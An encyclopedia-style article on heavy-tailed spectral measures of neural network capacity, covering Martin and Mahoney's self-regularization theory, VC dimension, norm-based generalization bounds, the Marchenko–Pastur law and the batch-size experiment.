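# Heavy-tailed spectral measures of neural network capacity

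## Weight matrices, their spectra and measures of capacity

Heavy-tailed spectral measures are scores, computed only from a trained neural network's weights, that are meant to indicate how well the network will do on examples outside its training data. Charles Martin, a consultant in San Francisco, and Michael Mahoney, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, developed them to compare networks of similar design trained on the same data with different settings. In *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019), they asked whether one can tell which network will have the best test accuracy "without peeking at the test data". They proposed fitting a power law to the upper end of each weight matrix's eigenvalue distribution and averaging the fitted exponents over the layers, weighting each exponent according to its layer's largest eigenvalue. Networks with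 lower scores should perform better on new examples.

Such a score is useful because engineers who compare many designs on one test set gradually tune their choices to that set, which makes the results too optimistic. Often there is also no data to use. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, point out that companies often train large models on undisclosed data, and that computing anything over a massive training set can be infeasible.

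A network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a weight matrix W, adds a second list (the biases) and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. This function is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs match the labels on the training examples. LeNet5, a digit-reading network from the 1990s, has one layer with a 2450 × 500 matrix, which contains 1,225,000 weights. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, hold their weights in a four-way array that one must first slice or flatten into matrices.

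Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong in a separate set, and it estimates the error on all future examples from the same source. The difference between them is the generalization gap. Martin and Mahoney (2018) retrained LeNet5 in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, and it reached 100% accuracy on the training digits and 99.25% on the test digits, a gap of 0.75 points. People use "generalization" loosely to mean either a small gap or a low test error. The gap equals the test error when a network fits its training data perfectly, but a network with 40% error on both sets has no gap and is still a poor classifier. Martin and Mahoney's target is test accuracy.

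### Why size stopped being a guide

Classical learning theory explains the gap through capacity. Capacity is a property of a whole class of functions, such as all those a given network design can compute as its weights vary (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). It measures how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data. The standard measure for yes-or-no classification is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of m points if some function in the class exactly reproduces each of the 2^m ways to label them. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane can split three points (not all on one line) in all eight ways but cannot do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

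By the central theorem, a large enough sample guarantees that training error is close to true error for every function in a class, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the class has a finite VC dimension. A smaller dimension gives a stronger guarantee.

Counting parameters is a cruder way to measure capacity, and it can fail badly. For example, the curves sin(αx) have one adjustable parameter but infinite VC dimension. In neural networks, though, parameter count and VC dimension do grow together. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that a ReLU network with P parameters and L layers has VC dimension at most a constant times P·L·log P, and that some networks come close to this limit. By either measure, a larger network should therefore be more prone to overfitting.

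An experiment with random labels showed how little this says about modern networks. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They then gave the training images random labels and trained again. These are their results with data augmentation and weight decay switched off:

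| Network | Parameters | Labels | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | true | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | random | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | true | 100.0 | 76.07 |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | random | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | true | 100.0 | 52.39 |
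| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | random | 100.0 | 10.48 |

The two Inception networks have the same design, number of parameters and VC dimension, but one has a gap of about 14 points and the other about 90, so a measure that depends only on the design can't explain the difference. Parameter counts also don't explain the differences in accuracy among the networks trained on true labels, since the fully connected network is only slightly larger than Inception but far less accurate. On ImageNet, a full-size Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy with a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

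Zhang and colleagues also showed that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, this comes to 103,072 parameters, a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has. Bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity (a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random binary labels) are then too loose to rule out any error rate.

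Sterkenburg and colleagues reject the defence that effective capacity is low because training reaches only a small, simple part of the class. Their reason is that training on random labels did reach functions that memorize noise. The classical theorem still holds, since it gives a condition for a guarantee and a network can do well without one. The puzzle concerns only networks that can fit their training data perfectly, and Wilson and colleagues note that large language models are often under-parameterized and never reach zero training loss.

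A useful capacity measure therefore has to depend on the weights that training produced. Some candidates use the norms of the weight matrices, though the bounds built on them have problems of their own. Others use spectral exponents. Both apply the word "capacity" to one trained network instead of a class of functions, so the classical theorem no longer applies. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations that call a single low-norm or easily described model "simple" and then expect it to generalize, because they know of no theorem that connects such properties to generalization. The same objection applies to a single network with a low spectral exponent, so much of the case for the exponent as a capacity measure has to rest on how well it tracks accuracy in practice.

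### Singular values and the spectrum

A matrix W stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretching factors. Their squares are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, whose entries are the dot products of the columns of W. For example, if W has rows (2, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 1), each column has squared length 5 and the dot product of the two columns is 4, so WᵀW has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Multiplying WᵀW by the vector (1, 1) gives (9, 9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1). The eigenvalues are therefore 9 and 1, and the singular values are 3 and 1.

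Rearranging the same six entries into the rows (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) keeps each column's squared length at 5 but changes the columns' product to 1, and the eigenvalues become 6 and 4. The total is still 10, because the eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the squared entries. The eigenvalues are closer together because the columns are less similar. This link between column similarity and the spacing of the eigenvalues is why Martin and Mahoney read the spectrum as a record of correlations in the weights.

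The empirical spectral density (ESD) of a matrix is the histogram of these eigenvalues. For the LeNet5 layer with 500 columns, the histogram contains 500 eigenvalues. Many authors first divide WᵀW by N, the number of rows, which rescales every eigenvalue by the same factor and doesn't change the histogram's shape.

### A sharp edge and a heavy tail

To see whether training has left a mark on a spectrum, one needs to know what the spectrum of pure noise looks like. The Marchenko–Pastur law, from 1967, supplies this. Suppose the entries of an N × M matrix, with N at least as large as M, are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and variance σ². As the matrix grows with the ratio Q = N/M held fixed, the ESD of WᵀW/N approaches the curve

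ρ(λ) = Q √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πσ²λ), for λ between λ₋ and λ₊,

and zero elsewhere, where the edges are λ± = σ²(1 ± 1/√Q)². It makes no difference whether the entries are bell-shaped or plus and minus ones, so long as the variance is finite.

For variance 1 and four rows per column, the edges are (1 − 1/2)² = 0.25 and (1 + 1/2)² = 2.25. A random 4,000 × 1,000 matrix should therefore have nearly all of its 1,000 eigenvalues between 0.25 and 2.25, with an average of 1. For Gaussian entries, the largest eigenvalue may slightly exceed the upper edge. Martin and Mahoney put the expected deviation at no more than about 0.02 for the layers they studied, which had about 400 columns or more.

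Networks start training from random weights, so a new layer follows this law closely. Trained layers depart from it to different degrees. In the LeNet5 layer, Martin and Mahoney found a bulk that fitted the Marchenko–Pastur curve very well up to an edge near 3.5. A few eigenvalues lay just above the edge, and a few isolated ones reached as far as 25. In the first fully connected layer of AlexNet, the image classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, the eigenvalues ran up to about 30 and the histogram tapered off with no visible edge.

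A power law is one way to describe that taper. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, contrast power laws with quantities that cluster around a typical value, such as the heights of adult men, where even the extremes are within about a factor of two of the average. City populations vary far more. The average American city, town or village had 8,226 people in 2000, a tiny fraction of New York's population. A quantity x has a power-law tail if its density is proportional to x^(−α) above some minimum x_min. The share of the tail beyond a given x is then (x/x_min)^(−(α−1)).

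A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. Of 1,000 tail eigenvalues, about 100 lie beyond ten times x_min when α = 2, but only about one does when α = 4. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope −α, while the Marchenko–Pastur curve bends and drops vertically at its upper edge, above which it is zero. Any real matrix has a largest eigenvalue, so the line must end somewhere, and deciding where it starts is a separate statistical problem. For the AlexNet layer, Martin and Mahoney obtained an α of about 2.29.

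### Scoring a measure against accuracy

Three statistics are commonly used to compare networks' scores with their known test accuracies. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line through the scores accounts for, from 0 to 1. It is sensitive to the sizes of the differences between networks, but does not show whether accuracy rises or falls as the score increases. Spearman's ρ uses only the networks' rankings by score and by accuracy. If d is the difference between a network's two ranks and n is the number of networks, then without ties ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of networks that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Both rank correlations range from −1 to 1.

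Here is an invented example:

| Network | Test accuracy (%) | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 5.0 |
| B | 74 | 4.0 |
| C | 76 | 3.6 |
| D | 78 | 3.8 |

The measure falls as accuracy rises, except that C and D are in the wrong order. R² is 0.83, ρ is −0.80 and τ is −0.67. A good capacity measure falls as accuracy rises, so its correlation with accuracy is negative, and a perfect ranking scores −1. The sign flips when a study uses error instead of accuracy. It also flips when *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) correlates measures with the generalization gap, so a good measure there scores close to +1.

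A perfect rank correlation is weaker evidence when there are few networks. Four networks can be ranked in 24 orders, so a measure unrelated to accuracy has a one in 24 chance of producing the predicted order. For five networks, the chance is one in 120. Wilson and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of exactly −1.00 between one of Martin and Mahoney's measures and accuracy in two older families of image classifiers, DenseNet and ResNet, which have four and five members respectively in the standard PyTorch library. The same library has only two Wide ResNets, so every measure scored either −1.00 or +1.00 in that family, the only values possible with two networks. Testing several families makes a perfect ranking by chance more likely. With six unrelated families of four networks, the chance of at least one is better than one in five.

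These odds also apply only if the alternative to a real connection is pure luck, which is often not the case. Jiang and colleagues warn that a setting such as depth can change both a network's measure and its generalization, even if the measure has no effect on generalization. In their experiments, a measure that tracked depth perfectly but ranked networks of equal depth at random would still have reached an overall τ of 0.362. Within the ResNet family, deeper networks are more accurate, so the negative of the number of layers would also score −1.00.

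## Why norm-based bounds grow with the network

The oldest capacity measures that depend on the trained weights measure how large those weights are. This works well for a linear predictor, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. If the weight vector has length at most M and every input vector has length at most B, then with n training examples the gap between training and test loss is at most about MB/√n, regardless of the number of weights. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, studied how far this result extends to deep networks.

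Two decades earlier, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* (Bartlett, 1997) had answered part of the question for networks of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at both extremes. The VC dimension counts a labelling as achievable even if the outputs are barely on the correct side of zero. Bartlett used a stricter measure, the fat-shattering dimension, which requires the outputs to clear a threshold by some distance γ. A two-layer network with unlimited units can have an infinite VC dimension, but its fat-shattering dimension stays finite if its weights are small.

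Suppose the absolute weights entering each unit add up to at most A. For a network with L layers and d inputs, trained on n examples, the test error then exceeds a training-set estimate by at most a multiple of (cA)^(L(L+1)/2) · √(log d / n), where c is a constant. This bound does not include the number of units, but its exponent grows with the number of layers, from 3 for two layers to 55 for ten.

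### A product over layers

Later bounds measure each layer with a matrix norm. The spectral norm ‖W‖σ is the largest singular value, and the Frobenius norm ‖W‖F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The earlier example matrix with eigenvalues 9 and 1 has spectral norm 3 and Frobenius norm √10 (about 3.16). Its rearranged version, with eigenvalues 6 and 4, has a lower spectral norm, 2.45, but the same Frobenius norm.

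Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, proved that the gap for a ReLU network is at most a constant times

B · 2^L · ‖W₁‖F · ‖W₂‖F ⋯ ‖W_L‖F / √n.

The proof removes one layer at a time. Removing a layer multiplies the bound by that layer's norm, and removing the ReLU multiplies it by another factor of 2. Width does not appear in the formula.

Norm-based bounds multiply the layers' norms because of how ReLU networks behave under rescaling. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's function and the product of the norms unchanged, but changes the sum of the norms. Multiplying only the last layer's weights by 10 increases the product tenfold without changing the predicted classes. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) therefore pairs norms with margins. An example's margin is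 the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. The margin also grows tenfold, so the ratio of the product to the margin does not change.

### The spectrally normalized margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, put these pieces together. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the following holds for every margin γ > 0 and all weights W₁, …, W_L:

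test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖ · R · ln h / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ),

where

R = ( ∏ ρᵢ‖Wᵢ‖σ ) · ( Σ (‖Wᵢᵀ − Mᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ / ‖Wᵢ‖σ)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

Õ hides constants and logarithms. A larger γ shrinks the second term but makes more training examples count as errors in the first. ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs. It is at most B√n, so if R and γ stayed fixed, the second term would shrink as 1/√n. The largest layer width, h, enters the second term only through its logarithm.

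R is the network's spectral complexity. In its first bracket, ρᵢ is the largest factor by which the nonlinear function after layer i can stretch the distance between two inputs. For the ReLU, this factor is 1. The bracket as a whole limits how far the network's output can move when its input moves by one unit. It appears in R because the proof replaces each weight matrix with an approximation from a finite list, and every later layer can magnify the resulting error by up to its spectral norm.

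The second bracket corrects for everything in a matrix besides its top direction. Its (2,1) norm adds up the lengths of the rows of Wᵢ − Mᵢ, where Mᵢ is a reference matrix that one must choose before training. Bartlett and colleagues suggest zero for AlexNet and the identity for ResNets, whose layers add a correction to their input. If Mᵢ is instead the random starting weights, the bracket reflects how far training has moved the network. With Mᵢ = 0, multiplying a layer by a constant does not change the bracket.

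### How size gets in

Size enters such bounds openly when the formula contains depth or width. The 2^L of Neyshabur and colleagues is one case. Another is a bound from 2018 that Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, take as their baseline. In place of the second bracket of R it has

L · √h · √( Σ ‖Wᵢ‖F² / ‖Wᵢ‖σ² ).

Network size also affects the bound through the norms. The second bracket of R has no explicit factor of L, but when Mᵢ = 0, each of the L ratios in its sum is at least 1, so the bracket is at least L^(3/2). Golowich and colleagues point out that, even if the product of spectral norms stayed constant, the bound would become trivial once L reached about the cube root of n. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that is about 37 layers, ignoring constants.

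Random matrices illustrate how quickly products of layer norms grow. Take ten square layers of width 1,000 whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1/1,000. Each layer has a million entries, so its squared Frobenius norm is about 1,000, and the product of the ten Frobenius norms is about 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the largest eigenvalue of each WᵀW is close to (1 + 1)² = 4, so each spectral norm is about 2 and their product is about 2¹⁰, or roughly 1,000. Every row has length close to 1, so with zero reference matrices the second bracket of R is about 500 × 10^(3/2), or 15,800. The 2018 factor is also about 15,800, because the rows have nearly equal length and the layers are alike.

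The table shows what happens when the network grows and the variance stays at one over the width:

| Random network | Product of Frobenius norms | Product of spectral norms | Spectral complexity R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers, width 1,000 | 10¹⁵ | 1.0 × 10³ | 1.6 × 10⁷ |
| 10 layers, width 2,000 | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.0 × 10³ | 3.2 × 10⁷ |
| 20 layers, width 1,000 | 10³⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 4.7 × 10¹⁰ |

Doubling the width multiplies the Frobenius product by 32 and does not change the spectral product, but R still doubles because of its second bracket. Doubling the depth squares both products.

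Training can increase the spectral norms further. In Martin and Mahoney's LeNet5 layer, the isolated eigenvalues make the spectral norm about √(25/3.5) = 2.7 times what the bulk alone would give. Ten such layers would raise the product of the spectral norms nearly 20,000-fold. A few very large eigenvalues therefore worsen a spectral-norm bound, whereas Martin and Mahoney take a heavier tail as a good sign.

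Golowich and colleagues replaced the factor of 2^L with √L by applying the peeling argument inside a logarithm, where the factors of 2 add instead of multiplying. They then showed that a shallow network followed by a simple one-dimensional function can approximate a deep network with controlled norms. This gave a bound that doesn't depend on depth or width as long as the product of Frobenius norms stays below a constant, but it shrinks only as n^(-1/4).

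They note that the proviso is demanding, because Frobenius norms of 2 per layer already make the bound grow as 2^L. The random layers above have Frobenius norms of about 32. With 50,000 examples, inputs of length 1, a margin of 1 and constants ignored, replacing the separate factor of 2^L with √L lowers the bound for the ten-layer network from about 5 × 10¹⁵ to about 10¹³. Both values are uninformative, since an error rate cannot exceed 1.

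Using spectral norms alone does not avoid this. Golowich and colleagues proved that the capacity of networks constrained only in spectral norm can grow with the square root of the width, and that a product of norms is in general unavoidable. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023), however, gives a size-free bound that requires the Frobenius norm for only the first layer and spectral norms for the rest. The bound builds on a result for a simpler class of functions, in which the number of examples needed is exponential in the squared ratio of the norm to the desired accuracy.

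### Bounds that rise with more training data

A guarantee should at least improve as the training set grows, as even the VC bounds do. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested whether norm-based bounds meet this requirement. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on training sets of different sizes from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used one example per update and a learning rate of 0.1, and stopped once the network classified 99% of the training digits correctly with a margin of at least 10, so that runs with different amounts of data were comparable.

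Test error fell with the number of training examples, n, roughly as n^(−0.43). The product of spectral norms grew about in proportion to n, and the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4. This growth outweighed the √n in the denominator of the bounds, so both the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and the 2018 bound rose as n^0.68 or faster. With sixteen times as much data, the test error would fall by about 70%, while the bounds would rise more than sixfold.

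The result depends on the training settings, though a good deal of it survives when they change:

| Setting | Trend in the bounds | Trend in test error |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, width 1,024, one example per update | n^0.68 | n^(−0.43) |
| Same, with 32 examples per update | n^(−0.23) | n^(−0.44) |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^(−0.066) | n^(−0.35) |

The bounds also rose at widths of 128 and 2,000. With larger batches or a single hidden layer they fell, but more slowly than the error. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, could cause part of the growth, because it keeps falling as a network's outputs get larger and so encourages larger weights. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore repeated the measurements with squared error, which doesn't have this effect, and the product of spectral norms still grew as about n^0.3.

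They attribute the failure to uniform convergence, the method of bounding the gap between training and test error for every function in a class at once. They constructed cases, including a linear classifier, in which training reaches a test error of at most some small ε but any two-sided bound of this type is at least about 1 − ε. This holds even if the class contains only the low-error classifiers that training actually produces. They argue that the learned decision boundary is simple overall but has tiny irregularities that depend on the particular training set. These irregularities barely affect the test error, but a bound over the whole class has to allow for them. The proof does not cover explicit regularization such as weight decay.

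### Loose bounds and wrong rankings

A bound on test error can fail by being vacuous or by misranking networks. It is vacuous if it is 100% or more, since it then guarantees nothing. It misranks two networks if it is lower for the one with the higher test error. Bounds of 10⁸, 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ for networks with test errors of 5%, 6% and 7% are all vacuous, but they rank the networks correctly. Bounds of 20% and 15% for networks with test errors of 5% and 6% are not vacuous, but they rank the networks in the wrong order. The rank correlation between bounds and test errors can therefore reveal misranking, but not whether the bounds are vacuous.

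Bartlett and colleagues showed experimentally that a loose bound can be informative. They trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels and tracked the generalization gap. The product of spectral norms followed the gap closely, but kept rising after the gap levelled off. Dividing by the margin removed this rise. The normalized margins also separated true labels from random ones and indicated that MNIST was easier than CIFAR-10. But these comparisons used essentially one architecture, so any factor of depth or width cancelled out.

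Nagarajan and Kolter's results are more damaging, because they concern how the bounds rank networks as well as how large the bounds are. When they held the training set at 16,384 digits and reduced the batch size, test error fell slightly while the bounds rose by about two orders of magnitude, so anyone using the bounds to choose a batch size would have chosen the wrong one. Other evidence is mixed. Martin and Mahoney found that a product of norms tracks the accuracy of published models, but Jiang and colleagues found that most measures based on spectral complexity correlated negatively with generalization when they varied the training settings.

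Norm-based measures are also difficult to use for comparing networks of different sizes. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) treats it as well established that these measures grow with model size. Larger networks in a family often have lower test error, and in those cases a measure that grows with size ranks the networks in the wrong order.

Dividing the logarithm of the norm product by the number of layers removes the effect of depth. For the random networks above, the base-10 logarithm of the Frobenius product is 15 with ten layers and 30 with twenty, but the average per layer is 1.5 in both. This average can be used to rank networks, but it is no longer a bound.

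### Bounds in 2025 and 2026

Norm-based bounds remain extremely loose. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) computes a recent one for a small convolutional network on MNIST and for ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The paper compares it with its own bounds, which use a second network, called the surrogate. Each of these starts with a tight bound proved for the surrogate and adds an allowance for how often the surrogate disagrees with the original network on a separate set of unlabelled examples.

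| Upper limit on test error | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-based bound | 3.14 × 10⁸ | 3.80 × 10²¹ |
| Bound from dividing up the input space | 86.55 | 90.58 |
| Surrogate with random weights | 4.83 | 28.13 |
| Compressed surrogate | 3.45 | 35.06 |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.79 | 17.36 |
| Measured test error | 0.50 | 5.84 |

The surrogate bounds are useful guarantees, but they explain little about the original network because its complexity does not enter the calculation. The tightest of them is computed by training the surrogate on a random part of the training set and testing it on the rest. This bound is close to an ordinary test-set estimate, and it requires data, unlike a measure computed from the weights alone.

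Most earlier non-vacuous bounds apply to a modified network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) cites a bound for the language model LLaMA2 that holds for versions with weights rounded to two bits but not necessarily for the originals. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) avoids weight norms by counting which features from a learned dictionary a language model uses. Its bound on the loss of Google's Gemma-2B is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for random guessing and 6.43 measured on the sample. For the smaller GPT-2, the bound is 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for random guessing, and it becomes vacuous when the calibration sample shrinks from 200,000 to 32,000.

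Norm-based bounds such as the 2018 one depend on how much random noise can be added to the weights before the outputs change too much. Yi and colleagues let that noise vary across directions and layers instead of keeping it uniform, which gives bounds comparable to or tighter than the earlier ones.

*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) uses the finding that trained weight matrices often have approximately low rank, meaning that they act on only a few directions. Even if every spectral norm is 1, a bound based on the product of Frobenius norms requires about r^L examples for a network of L layers when each matrix has rank r and equal non-zero singular values. At its low-rank end, the paper's bound requires about h·r·L² examples, where h is the width. For ten layers of width 1,000 and rank 10, that lowers the number from 10¹⁰ to 10⁶, ignoring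 constants and logarithms, which is still 20 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, replace weight norms with the spectrum of the features, the numbers that each layer produces on the training inputs. Their bound gives each trained network its own complexity instead of using one limit for a whole class. Simplified, the gap is at most about

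√( (1/n) Σ (hᵢ + hᵢ₋₁) · rᵢ ),

where hᵢ is the width of layer i and rᵢ is the effective number of directions that the features entering that layer occupy. If a few eigenvalues of the features dominate the others, rᵢ is small. In their experiments the bound fell as networks grew, because the features of larger networks were compressed into fewer directions, and most layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had an effective rank near zero. The unconditional version of the theorem also involves features on unseen data. Li and Xu can replace these with training features under an additional condition, but proving that ordinary networks satisfy it is still an open problem.

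## How training gives a weight spectrum a heavy tail

To explain the large eigenvalues that norm-based bounds penalize, Martin and Mahoney model a trained weight matrix as noise plus signal, W ≈ W_rand + Δ. W_rand resembles the random matrix that training started from, and Δ holds the correlations that training added. As Δ grows, the ESD moves away from the Marchenko–Pastur curve. They sort the resulting shapes into "5+1 phases", five that follow a regular order and one that is pathological.

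Regularization is anything that keeps a network from fitting noise, such as a penalty on large weights. Martin and Mahoney interpret each later phase as stronger regularization, which arises during training even without an explicit penalty. They call this theory heavy-tailed self-regularization (HT-SR).

### The 5+1 phases

In the random-like phase, the Marchenko–Pastur curve fits the whole ESD. A network that has learned something can still be in this phase, because a weak signal does not show in the spectrum. Suppose Δ is a single direction with singular value s, added to an N × M noise matrix whose entries have variance 1. An eigenvalue separates from the bulk only if s exceeds (NM)^(1/4). For a 4,000 × 1,000 matrix, this threshold is about 45, while the largest singular value of the noise is about 95. A learned direction with singular value 40 would therefore leave the ESD looking like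 pure noise.

Bleeding-out begins when the signal reaches the threshold. A few eigenvalues form a small shelf at or just beyond the upper edge, and it is hard to tell from one matrix which of them belong to the bulk.

In the bulk-plus-spikes phase, one or more eigenvalues stand well clear of a bulk that still follows the Marchenko–Pastur curve. A single direction of strength s puts its eigenvalue at

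λ_max = (M/N + s²/N)(1 + N/s²).

For the matrix above, s = 100 gives 3.85, compared with a bulk edge of 2.25. The LeNet5 layer described earlier is in this phase, with some bleeding-out. Martin and Mahoney compare the phase to ridge regression, in which a penalty on squared weights suppresses directions below a certain strength, because in both cases a definite size separates signal from noise. They also define a "soft rank", the bulk edge divided by the largest eigenvalue, which is 1 for noise and about 3.5/25 = 0.14 for LeNet5.

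In the bulk-decay phase, the separation between the bulk and the spikes is less clear. Many more eigenvalues lie above the bulk edge, the spikes are farther out, and the histogram tapers off at the edge instead of dropping. No choice of variance makes the Marchenko–Pastur curve fit well. Martin and Mahoney take this to mean that the learned correlations no longer fit into a few separate directions. They saw this shape in a layer of InceptionV3 and suggested that the network might benefit from further tuning.

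In the heavy-tailed phase, the bulk has no usable edge, and a power law describes the ESD better. The soft rank is at or near zero, although the matrix still acts on nearly all directions. Martin and Mahoney interpret this to mean that the network has learned correlations of every strength, with no cutoff between signal and noise. They found such spectra in AlexNet and in nearly every other large pretrained network they examined, and speculated that all large, well-optimized networks have them.

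Rank collapse is the "+1" in Martin and Mahoney's "5+1" phases of training. A large share of the eigenvalues falls to zero, and one or a few very large ones dominate. Martin and Mahoney regard this as over-regularization, and they produced it by penalizing the weights extremely heavily.

A single training run doesn't have to pass through all of these stages. When Martin and Mahoney trained a small version of AlexNet with 16 examples per update, its first fully connected layer reached the bulk-plus-spikes stage within a few passes through the data. After that, the largest eigenvalue rose only from about 3 to about 4.

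### The batch-size experiment

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights using the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples. Martin and Mahoney took the small AlexNet, which has two convolutional and three fully connected layers, and trained it on CIFAR-10 with nine batch sizes from 500 down to 2. They held the learning rate at 0.01 and the momentum at 0.9, and stopped each run by a criterion on the loss. For each batch size they pooled the spectra of ten runs. In the first fully connected layer, a 4,096 × 384 matrix, the ESD changed as follows:

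| Batch size | ESD | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 500 and 250 | Marchenko–Pastur curve, no outliers | Random-like |
| 100 | A small group of outliers at the edge | Bleeding-out |
| 32 | Outliers well separated from the bulk | Bulk-plus-spikes |
| Between 32 and 2 | Spikes larger and more spread out | Bulk-decay |
| 2 | Main part of the spectrum almost touches the spikes | Heavy-tailed |

The second layer went through four of the five phases. Martin and Mahoney plotted the accuracies but did not list them. Test accuracy was highest at very small batch sizes and fell gradually as the batches grew. Training accuracy was roughly flat up to a batch size of about 100 and then fell too. Martin and Mahoney first linked heavier tails to better generalization here. Their explanation is that small batches let training pick up fine correlations in the data that averaging over a large batch hides.

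The experiment confounds batch size with the number of updates. With 50,000 training images, one pass through the data takes 100 updates at batch size 500 but 25,000 at batch size 2. Because the learning rate was the same, the extra updates may explain why the small-batch networks had heavier tails and better accuracy. In the 2021 journal version, Martin and Mahoney report substantially the same results after running the computations ten times longer, but that is much less than the 250-fold difference in updates.

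That version is also more cautious. The 2018 text said its results "demonstrate" why large batches generalize worse, while the later one says they "suggest" an explanation and disclaims any strong causal claim. It cites experiments by Shallue and colleagues (2018), who found that large batches do not by themselves harm test performance if enough computation is available. It adds that varying the learning rate would have had the same effect on the spectrum. The experiment does establish that one training setting can change the spectrum and the accuracy together in one small network.

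### Random matrices with heavy-tailed entries

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the random-like phase, and Martin and Mahoney wanted a comparable random model for the heavy-tailed one. They used matrices with independent entries whose density falls off as 1/|x|^(1+μ), so that a smaller μ means more extreme entries. The exact distribution of the entries matters little in a large matrix. Distributions that lead to the same spectral behaviour form a universality class, and there are three for heavy-tailed entries:

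| μ | Variance of entries | ESD of a large matrix | α = 1 + μ/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Infinite | Power law with no edge | 1 to 2 |
| 2 to 4 | Finite | Power-law tail at any practical size | 2 to 3 |
| Above 4 | Finite | Marchenko–Pastur, with stray eigenvalues near the edge | Does not apply |

The relation α = 1 + μ/2 follows from the effect of a single very large entry. An entry of size x creates an eigenvalue of about x², up to overall scaling. The share of entries larger than x falls as x^(−μ), so the share of eigenvalues larger than λ falls as λ^(−μ/2). Differentiating this share gives an eigenvalue density that falls as λ^(−(1+μ/2)).

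Entries in the middle class have finite variance, so the Marchenko–Pastur law still holds in the limit and the share of eigenvalues beyond the edge shrinks to zero. But the largest eigenvalue keeps growing, as M^(4/μ−1) for a matrix with M columns and a fixed aspect ratio. With μ = 3, going from 1,000 to 8,000 columns doubles it. In matrices of realistic size, the fitted exponent differs from 1 + μ/2, so Martin and Mahoney replace the formula with a straight line, α ≈ aμ + b, where a and b have to be fitted.

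In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, Martin and Mahoney (2019) obtained an α of about 2.25 for AlexNet's 4,096 × 1,000 matrix. The simple formula converts this to μ = 2.5. They placed nearly all the large pretrained networks they examined in the class with μ between 2 and 4.

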